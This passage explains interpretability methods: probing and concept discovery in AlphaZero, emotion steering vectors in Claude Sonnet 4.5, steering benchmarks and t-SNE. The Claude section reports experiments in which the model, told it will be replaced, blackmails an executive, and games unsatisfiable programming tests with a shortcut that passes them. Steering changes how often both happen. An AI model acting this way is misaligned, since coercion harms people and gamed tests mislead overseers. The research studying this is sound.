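predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here the c's are the concept values, the w's are fitted weights and b is a constant. Tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

In one version, the c's were only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. In another version, the c's were six of Stockfish's formulas. The weights for material and space differed significantly from zero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps, and they grew substantially from 32,000 steps onward.

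The sixth formula, "imbalance", adjusts the score for particular combinations of pieces. Probes could decode it from early layers but not from the last one, and its weight in predicting the value was close to zero. A researcher who probed only the early layers might have concluded that imbalance mattered to AlphaZero's evaluation.

This regression still can't show that the network uses a concept. In ordinary games, the side with more material often also has more mobile pieces, so the fitted weight for one concept can reflect the other's effect, as with rulers and dark moles.

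Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, examined games between AlphaZero checkpoints before seeing the other results. The version trained for 32,000 steps had beaten the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which he attributed mainly to a better grasp of material. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss, and he thought the main difference was its understanding of king safety. His account matches the order of learning in the regression, where material came first.

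### Vectors from AlphaZero's own choices

The levelling-off at layer 10 leaves about half of the network unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers select moves or compute features that were not on their list of concepts. They also tried nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns and needs no concept labels. Some patterns made sense to people, but most of those in the later layers did not.

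Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that chess players might not have. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction along which the preferred line lies further than a rejected one at every step:

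minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and v is the concept vector. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Finding the smallest v that meets such conditions is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a computer can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. (As written, a vector of zeros would meet all the conditions, so a working version needs something extra, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.)

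Suppose a layer has two activations and the minimum gap is 1. The preferred line gives the points (4, 3) and (3, 2), and the rejected line gives (2, 2) both times. The differences are (2, 1) and (1, 0). The second difference requires v₁ to be at least 1, and v₁ = 1 is enough for the first, so the smallest solution is (1, 0). The second activation also differs at the first step, but its weight is 0 because it isn't needed to meet the minimum gap.

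Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, but this still gives far fewer inequalities than the 16,384 activations in the layer they used most. Some vector will therefore nearly always satisfy the inequalities, for the same reason that a classifier can separate two arbitrary sets of photographs. Finding one is very weak evidence of a concept, so the method relies heavily on the steps that follow.

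### Filters for teachability and novelty

A vector that captures a general idea should apply to positions other than the one it came from. Schut and colleagues searched for positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities, and called these positions prototypes. They then tested whether a weaker player could learn from the prototypes.

The weaker player was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in less than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained this "student" to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, by minimising

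KL = Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over the possible moves. If the teacher gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives both 0.5, this is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

They tested the student on prototypes it had not seen and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on prototypes learned the concept faster. But it also did better on random positions, so part of its advantage may be that prototypes are better training material in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

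To judge whether a concept was novel, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters, the highest-rated class of human players. They ran positions from both sets of games through the network and computed the main directions in which each set of activations varies. A concept counted as novel if combining directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than combining the same number from the grandmasters' games, no matter how many directions were used.

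For example, suppose the concept vector is (0, 1), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The multiple of (1, 0) closest to the concept vector is (0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1. The closest multiple of (0.6, 0.8) leaves a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.64.

This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. But the score only compares how AlphaZero's network represents two collections of games, and a grandmaster could know an idea well but rarely get to play it.

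### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

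| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6%, which would be right if the fourth player had done 16 puzzles in the last phase.)

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average agrees with the table, but the standard error looks too small. With eight gains and two losses adding up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be 2.7 standard errors above zero, but this calculation treats the 13 results as independent, although they came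 from only four players.

The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The players may have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because AlphaZero's solutions taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they search for unobvious ideas all the time. A second group of players could have studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the student network but not for the human players. They also tested each concept on only one player, with four puzzles or fewer per phase, so a single easy puzzle could change the result for a concept by 25 percentage points.

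The study is reasonable evidence that very strong players can quickly learn something from AlphaZero's lines, but much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent.

### Names without vectors and vectors without names

One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats to that same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

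Another puzzle for this concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers summarize the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description fits many good chess plans, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. To learn more, they fitted a graph of relationships between the new vector and vectors for known concepts, and found links to "space" and "recapture". Such a graph can show how an unfamiliar vector relates to familiar ones, but it doesn't explain the part that is new.

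McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, knew exactly what each probe was trained to predict because they had the formula, but they could find only concepts that somebody had written a formula for. A formula may also capture the human idea poorly. AlphaZero might encode king safety as a grandmaster understands it even if a probe fails to predict Stockfish's king-safety score.

Schut and colleagues' search shares the probes' assumption that a concept is a direction, and it also has limitations of its own. The filters discard anything that a weak checkpoint can't learn from examples, which could include the most advanced ideas. A plan may also rest on several ideas, which the optimisation would then combine into a single vector.

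A vector that separates preferred lines from rejected ones need not be the reason for the preference. Testing whether it is requires changing the activations and checking whether the network chooses different moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, included a test of this kind that amplified concepts inside the network.

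## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5: adding a vector to see what it does

Researchers often test a concept vector by adding it to a language model's activations while the model writes, which is called steering. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They computed vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and tested whether adding these vectors changed the model's choices.

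### From stories to vectors

The model wrote the example texts itself. For each emotion, the researchers gave it 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice, and asked for 12 one-paragraph stories per topic about a character who felt that emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. The researchers banned the name of the emotion and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

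The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The model keeps a separate list for every token. They averaged the lists within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's vector is a difference of averages:

v = average for stories with this emotion − average for all 171 emotions

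The contrast set is therefore other emotional stories, not random text, much as in a relative CAV. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so most topic differences should cancel out.

The vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the principal components that together explained half of the variance in their activations. They removed these components from each vector:

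v′ = v − (u₁ · v)u₁ − (u₂ · v)u₂ − …

The u's are the components, each with length 1. If v is (3, 4) and the only component is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4). The main findings also held without this correction.

The correction can remove only what varies in the neutral dialogues. If desperate characters have debts and deadlines more often than other characters, the "desperate" vector may partly represent debts and deadlines. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

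### What the vectors respond to

A language model assigns a logit to every possible next token. The researchers computed which tokens' logits each vector raises most directly. For "sad" these included "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and for "desperate" they included "urgent" and "bankrupt". The researchers also searched a large collection of other documents for the passages with the strongest activation along each vector, and these passages matched the vector's emotion.

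Vocabulary alone could explain much of this, because a story that avoids the word "desperate" can still use the words that usually occur near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the story test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. He represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, ignoring their order. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions, written by another model from the same instructions. The averages identified the right emotion for 41–51% of new stories, compared with 8% for guessing.

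A test with numbers is harder to explain this way. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. The dose was 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. In early layers, the "terrified" vector's activation did not clearly differ between the two. In later layers it was much higher for the dangerous dose, although only one digit had changed. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't test cases like this.

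The vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words. Their activations just before the model's reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional tone (0.87) than their activations at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state, one that a character has even while hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues covering 15 emotions. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data, which the held-out dialogues would have shared.

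### From a slope to a step

A TCAV score depends on conceptual sensitivity, the slope of a logit along the vector. An analyst who steers a model actually moves the activations:

a′ = a + αv

Here v has length 1 and α is the size of the step. The rest of the network runs on a′ instead of a. If α is tiny, the logit changes by about α times the conceptual sensitivity, so the two methods agree. For larger steps, as in Pfau and colleagues' variant of TCAV, the analyst has to run the network to measure the change.

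The analyst can add the vector at every token while a language model writes, then read the result. A decision to blackmail somebody may take hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the earlier ones, so the slope of a single logit would not measure it.

Steering is stronger evidence of a causal effect because the behaviour changes while the prompt and parameters stay the same. However, it only shows what happens when the activations contain more or less of the vector than they otherwise would. It doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction when nobody interferes.

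### Preferences, blackmail and rigged tests

Sofroniew and colleagues first steered the model's stated preferences. They gave it pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They converted the choices into scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

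The researchers then added a vector while the model read the descriptions of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effects of adding each vector closely matched the earlier correlations (r = 0.85).

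In the blackmail test, the model plays an AI assistant at a company. It learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

Another experiment gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one task, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than was realistic. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so a program could pass by using a shortcut formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

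The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or used such a trick. The added or subtracted vector was 5% as long as a typical activation vector at the same layer.

| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Trick in the list task | desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Trick in the list task | calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

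Across seven programming tasks, the model used such tricks about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at 10% strength and about 70% of the time when they added it at that strength.

These effects are too specific to come from disturbance alone. Reversing a vector reversed its effect, and adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" activation, even before the model began its reply. This is only a correlation across six prompts, but it suggests the direction also matters in ordinary runs.

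Adding the "angry" vector made blackmail more common up to a strength of about 2.5%, then less common, which the slope at zero alone would not have predicted. At 10%, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. It was no better behaved, although the blackmail rate alone could suggest that anger had made it safer.

A model's text doesn't always show that it has been steered. In the list task, a model steered with "desperate" used the trick, but its text was calm and businesslike. Subtracting "calm" instead produced text in capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

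Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" also caused problems in these tests, because it made the model agree with users too readily. Subtracting them made it harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with "loving" added, it called the paintings a gift.

### What this says about feeling

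Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help cause this. They stress that the experiments don't show that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether it could.

Some of their results are also evidence against treating a vector as the model's own mood. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. Their activation changes with the text from one phrase to the next, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers point out that a language model can draw on earlier text at any point, so it may behave consistently without a persistent state. They also note that similar methods could produce vectors for hunger or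 physical soreness, which hardly apply to a language model.

### Does every concept have a direction?

Steering with one vector assumes that a concept has a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is somewhat broader. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the hypothesis that linear subspaces of a network's representations encode concepts. A linear subspace can be a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin.

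The emotion vectors fit the hypothesis well. Directions computed from stories were also active on other kinds of text, and they changed the model's behaviour when the researchers added them to its activations. Similar emotions had similar vectors. The direction along which the 171 vectors varied most explained 26% of their variance. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along this direction correlated with ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81). Sofroniew and colleagues aren't surprised by this, because they would expect a simple model of word meanings to show a similar structure.

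The days of the week are a well-known counter-example to the idea of one direction per concept. Some language models arrange them in a circle, which makes sense because Monday follows Sunday. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Sunday is then at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate can't distinguish it from Tuesday. Adding a fixed vector also can't move every day forward by one, because going from Monday to Tuesday takes a step of (−0.38, 0.78), while going from Thursday to Friday takes a step of (0, −0.87). An analyst would have to rotate the points instead.

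The circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. The days of the week are therefore a counterexample to the claim that every concept has a single direction, but they are consistent with the broader hypothesis. Concepts encoded in curved or separate regions, like those that Crabbé and van der Schaar's method is designed for, are a more serious problem for that hypothesis.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, argue that concepts such as sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) also occupy several dimensions. Their method finds the principal directions of the activations for positive and negative sentences together, then multiplies the part of an activation that lies along each direction by

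γ = σ / (σ + 1/α²)

Here σ measures how strong the activations usually are along that direction, and α is a setting. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its value, and one with σ = 0.1 keeps about 9%. In their tests, 13% of outputs were degenerate, compared with 58% when they added a single vector.

That doesn't show that all the retained directions belong to the concept. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues say their method also keeps stylistic and contextual features that accompany sentiment. They consider this an advantage, but it would be a flaw if the aim were to change only sentiment.

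### Steps that are too large

Adding a vector can push activations outside the range in which the model normally works. The strengths in the emotion experiments may be large for a space with many dimensions, even though the percentages look small. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the part of an activation vector that lies along a randomly chosen direction is typically 1/√4096, or about 1.6%, of the vector's length. A step of 5% of the vector's length is about three times as large, and the 50% strength used in the preference experiment is about 32 times as large. These ratios are rough, because activations vary more along meaningful directions than along random ones and the size of Claude's layers isn't public.

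If a large step damages the model in general, its behaviour may change for reasons that have little to do with the concept. An analyst can reduce this risk by testing several strengths to see whether the effect already appears at small ones, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for blackmail. Another check is whether the model still writes fluently and does what the user asked, which Wu and colleagues include in their steering score.

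### Detecting a concept and steering with it

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. The methods that need training train on 144 example texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. AxBench then tests detection and steering separately.

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), follows the user's instruction (i) and reads as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

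score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by producing answers that are full of the concept but don't address the question.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
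| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example texts that contain it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large collection of directions, using only a few at a time. People or other models then have to work out what each direction represents. LoRA changes the model itself by training a small set of additional weights.

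The difference of averages and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of averages steers more than twice as well. We would expect this if the probe's direction includes activations that only help cancel noise, like the second activation in the stripes example.

Both methods work much less well than asking the model to include the concept. Detection scores are also weak evidence of anything deeper than word choice, since a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.914. With all the steering methods, larger steps made the model follow instructions less well.

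The low score for sparse autoencoders depends partly on their labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose labels by matching each direction's activity to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of these sites' topics, the relabelled directions steered about as well as LoRA. Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new labels, possibly because those labels were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage because the model was trained to follow instructions. But prompting can't show a researcher what a direction does inside the model.

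### Removing what comes along with the concept

Adding a concept vector to a model also adds any confound the vector contains. To measure the harm this does, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For each of ten AxBench concepts, they built two training sets of equal size. One had a natural mixture of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single group of topics.

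They computed vectors by subtracting the average for all the concepts, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions. With the skewed examples, the vectors pointed mostly towards the topic (cosine similarity 0.85), and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers removed the topic direction, which they knew because they had planted it, the score was 0.583.

Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), doesn't need to know the topic. It gives every direction u of length 1 a value:

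value(u) = spread of the target concept along u − r × average spread of the other concepts along u

The spread along a direction u is the average squared position of the activations along u, measured from the average of all the concepts. The setting r controls how strongly the method penalises directions along which the other concepts also spread. Suppose the target concept has a spread of 5 along one direction and 9 along another, while the other concepts have average spreads of 1 and 9. With r = 1, subtracting the others' average spread from the target's gives values of 4 and 0, so the first direction ranks higher even though the target spreads more along the second. The method finds a set of perpendicular directions with the highest total value and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them.

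With the skewed examples, the CCS vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the topic. Their steering score was 0.543, which is 12% lower than with the balanced examples. The score for the uncorrected vectors dropped by 46%.

Xenos and colleagues then compared CCS with six other steering methods on three language models, using tests of AxBench concepts, emotions, personality traits and truthfulness. CCS scored highest of the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and test. On AxBench with the larger Gemma 2 model, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference of averages and 1.03 for prompting. On emotions with the same model, it scored 89 out of 100, compared with 77 for prompting. These AxBench scores aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' because a different model did the rating, but ratings by 23 people gave the same ranking of methods.

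The researchers tuned CCS separately for each concept. With fixed settings, its AxBench score on Gemma fell from 0.84 to 0.70, still above the 0.53 of the best competing steering method. All these results come from CCS's developers.

CCS can separate a confound from a concept only if the other concepts' examples also vary along it. If debts appeared only in the stories about desperate people, the method would keep the debt direction as part of desperation. To find out whether debt matters, a researcher would need stories about desperate people with no money troubles and stories about calm people in debt.

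## Handwritten digits: how t-SNE draws a map

A t-SNE map requires no examples of a named concept, unlike a vector for desperation. Van der Maaten and Hinton demonstrated t-SNE on MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. The pictures have the same format as those in 3Blue1Brown's lesson, so each is a point whose coordinates are its 784 brightness values.

### From distances to affinities

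t-SNE is a revision of stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis (2002) presented in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*. For each point i, SNE gives every other point j a probability of being picked as i's neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here exp(z) means e to the power of z, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between points i and j, and the sum runs over all points except i. The numerator is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on point i, with a width σᵢ called the bandwidth. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. They are called conditional affinities because the value for a pair of points depends on which of the two is taken as i.

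Suppose four points A, B, C and D lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The squared distances from A to the others are 1, 4 and 9. With a bandwidth of 1, the three exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing by this total gives affinities of about 0.81 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.01 for D. C is only twice as far from A as B is, but its affinity is less than a quarter of B's. (Adding the same constant to all the squared distances would change nothing, because it cancels in the division.)

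### Searching for the bandwidth

No single bandwidth suits every point. In a dense region, a wide bell curve would count hundreds of points as neighbours, while in a sparse region a narrow one might count only the nearest. The analyst therefore chooses a perplexity, and the program finds the bandwidth that gives each point that perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the affinities are spread. If a point had ten neighbours with affinities of 0.1 each, H would be log₂ 10 and the perplexity would be 10. For A, H is about 0.79 and the perplexity is only about 1.7, because A has one strong neighbour, one weak one and a third with negligible affinity.

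A wider bell curve always spreads the affinities more evenly, so the program can find the right bandwidth by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Suppose the analyst wants a perplexity of 2. For A, a bandwidth of 1 gives a perplexity of 1.7 and a bandwidth of 2 gives 2.8, so the right bandwidth lies between 1 and 2. The program tries 1.5 and gets 2.5, which narrows the range to between 1 and 1.5. It then tries 1.25 and gets 2.2, then 1.125 and gets 1.9. After a few more steps it settles at about 1.16 and repeats the search for the next point.

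If all the distances in a dataset doubled, the search would double every bandwidth and the affinities would stay the same. Van der Maaten and Hinton report that typical perplexities are between 5 and 50 and that the results are fairly robust to changes in perplexity.

### The crowding problem

SNE computes affinities on the map in the same way, except that all the bell curves have the same fixed width. If yᵢ is the position of point i on the map, its affinity to point j is exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) divided by the sum of exp(−‖yᵢ − yₖ‖²) over all other points k. The program then moves the points until the map affinities match the data affinities as closely as possible.

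Hinton and Roweis tried this on pictures of the digits 0 to 4, with a perplexity of 15. SNE separated the five digits quite cleanly without using the labels, and slant and stroke thickness varied smoothly within each group. But Hinton and Roweis had chosen digits that don't look much alike. They write that with more classes, SNE separated similar pairs, such as 3 and 5, less well.

Van der Maaten and Hinton blame the "crowding problem", which arises from how volume grows with distance. They estimate that pictures of digits vary in roughly ten independent ways, so the points fill a region that is locally about ten-dimensional. In ten dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If 1,024 points are spread evenly within a distance of 2 from some digit, only about one of them is within a distance of 1. On a flat map, a disc of radius 2 has only four times the area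 of a disc of radius 1. To give each of the 1,024 points as much area as the disc of radius 1, the map would have to place some of them as far away as 32.

At that distance, the bell curve gives an affinity of almost zero, which is too low for points that are only moderately far apart in the data. SNE therefore pulls them inwards. Each pull is very weak, but together the many pulls crowd the points into the middle of the map, so no gaps form between the groups.

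### A curve with a heavy tail

t-SNE replaces the bell curve on the map with 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between two map points. This is the shape of Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in the name comes from. It has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls towards zero much more slowly than the bell curve. The table shows how far apart two map points must be to have a given similarity, before the division that turns similarities into affinities.

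| Similarity | Distance with exp(−d²) | Distance with 1/(1 + d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

Close neighbours stay about as close as before, but points with a similarity of 0.01 can be almost five times as far apart. This makes room for the moderately distant points. t-SNE deliberately keeps the bell curve for the data, so the two curves differ.

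An earlier remedy, UNI-SNE, kept the bell curve but gave every pair of map points a small minimum affinity, which made dissimilar points repel each other slightly. But if two halves of a group drifted far apart early, nearly all of the affinity between them came from this minimum and hardly changed with distance, so nothing pulled them back together.

### One affinity for each pair

The conditional affinities are lopsided. A's affinity for B is 0.81, but with the same bandwidth, B's affinity for A is only 0.45, because B is equally close to C. t-SNE combines the two into one number for the pair:

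pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of points. For A and B, this is (0.81 + 0.45)/8, or about 0.157. Dividing by 2n makes the affinities add up to 1 when each pair counts twice, once in each order.

With the formula above, each point's affinities add up to more than 1/(2n), so even an outlier has some influence on the map. A simpler way to get one number per pair would be to use the same bandwidth everywhere and divide each similarity by the total over all pairs. A point far from all the others would then have tiny affinities, and its place on the map would hardly affect the result.

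On the map, the affinity of a pair is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points k and l, again in both orders.

### What counts as a good map

t-SNE looks for the map that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Schut and colleagues used the same measure to compare a student network's move probabilities with its teacher's.

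The measure treats the two possible kinds of mistake differently. Suppose a pair of close neighbours has 10% of the total affinity in the data, but the map puts the two points so far apart that they have only 0.1%. If the map gets the relative sizes of all the other affinities right, the cost is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that the pair has only 0.1% of the affinity in the data, and the map wrongly puts the points together and gives them 10%. The cost is

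0.001 × ln(0.001/0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9) ≈ 0.10

The pair's own term is slightly negative here, so the mistake is penalised only because the map affinities must add up to 1, which leaves less for the true neighbours. This penalty can't exceed about 0.105, however far apart the two points are in the data, while the penalty for separating two true neighbours grows without limit as they move apart on the map. So t-SNE puts more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping distant points apart.

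### Attraction and repulsion

To improve a map, the program computes the gradient of the cost with respect to each point's position and moves the point in the opposite direction. The gradient for point i is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) splits this into two sums. The sum with pᵢⱼ pulls point i towards its neighbours in the data, and the sum with qᵢⱼ pushes it away from all other points on the map, most strongly from nearby ones. If pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ are equal, the pull and push between points i and j cancel.

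Suppose the map shows A, B, C and D on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, exactly as in the data. The similarities 1/(1 + d²) for distances of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and over all pairs, in both orders, they add up to 4. If all the data bandwidths are 1, these are the forces on A:

| Other point | Affinity in the data | Affinity on the map | Attraction | Repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
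| B | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| D | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Total | | | 0.374 | 0.360 |

B attracts A more strongly than it repels it, while C and D repel A more strongly than they attract it. Overall, A is pulled towards the others with a force of 0.014. The same calculation shows that B is pulled towards A with a force of 0.113. By symmetry, C is pulled towards D as strongly as B is towards A, and D is pulled towards the others as strongly as A is, so the first step begins to open a gap in the middle of the evenly spaced row. Because t-SNE uses different curves for the data and the map, an exact copy of the data is generally not the map with the lowest cost.

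The attraction between two neighbours weakens slowly as they move apart on the map. The factor d/(1 + d²) falls from 0.5 at a distance of 1 to about 0.1 at a distance of 10. Van der Maaten and Hinton argue that this lets t-SNE reunite parts of a group that separate early on, which UNI-SNE had difficulty doing.

### Where to start and how to move

The 2008 version starts by placing all points at random very close to the centre of the map, typically about 0.01 away in each direction. It then repeats this update:

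new position = current position − η × gradient + α × (current position − previous position)

(The paper prints a plus sign before η, which would make the map worse with each step.) The step size η determines how far the points move. A would move by 0.014 with a step size of 1, but by 1.4 with a step size of 100, which would overshoot B. Larger step sizes work for datasets with thousands of points because each pair has a much smaller affinity, which makes the gradients smaller. The last term, momentum, repeats part of the previous move, which speeds up progress when a point keeps moving in the same direction.

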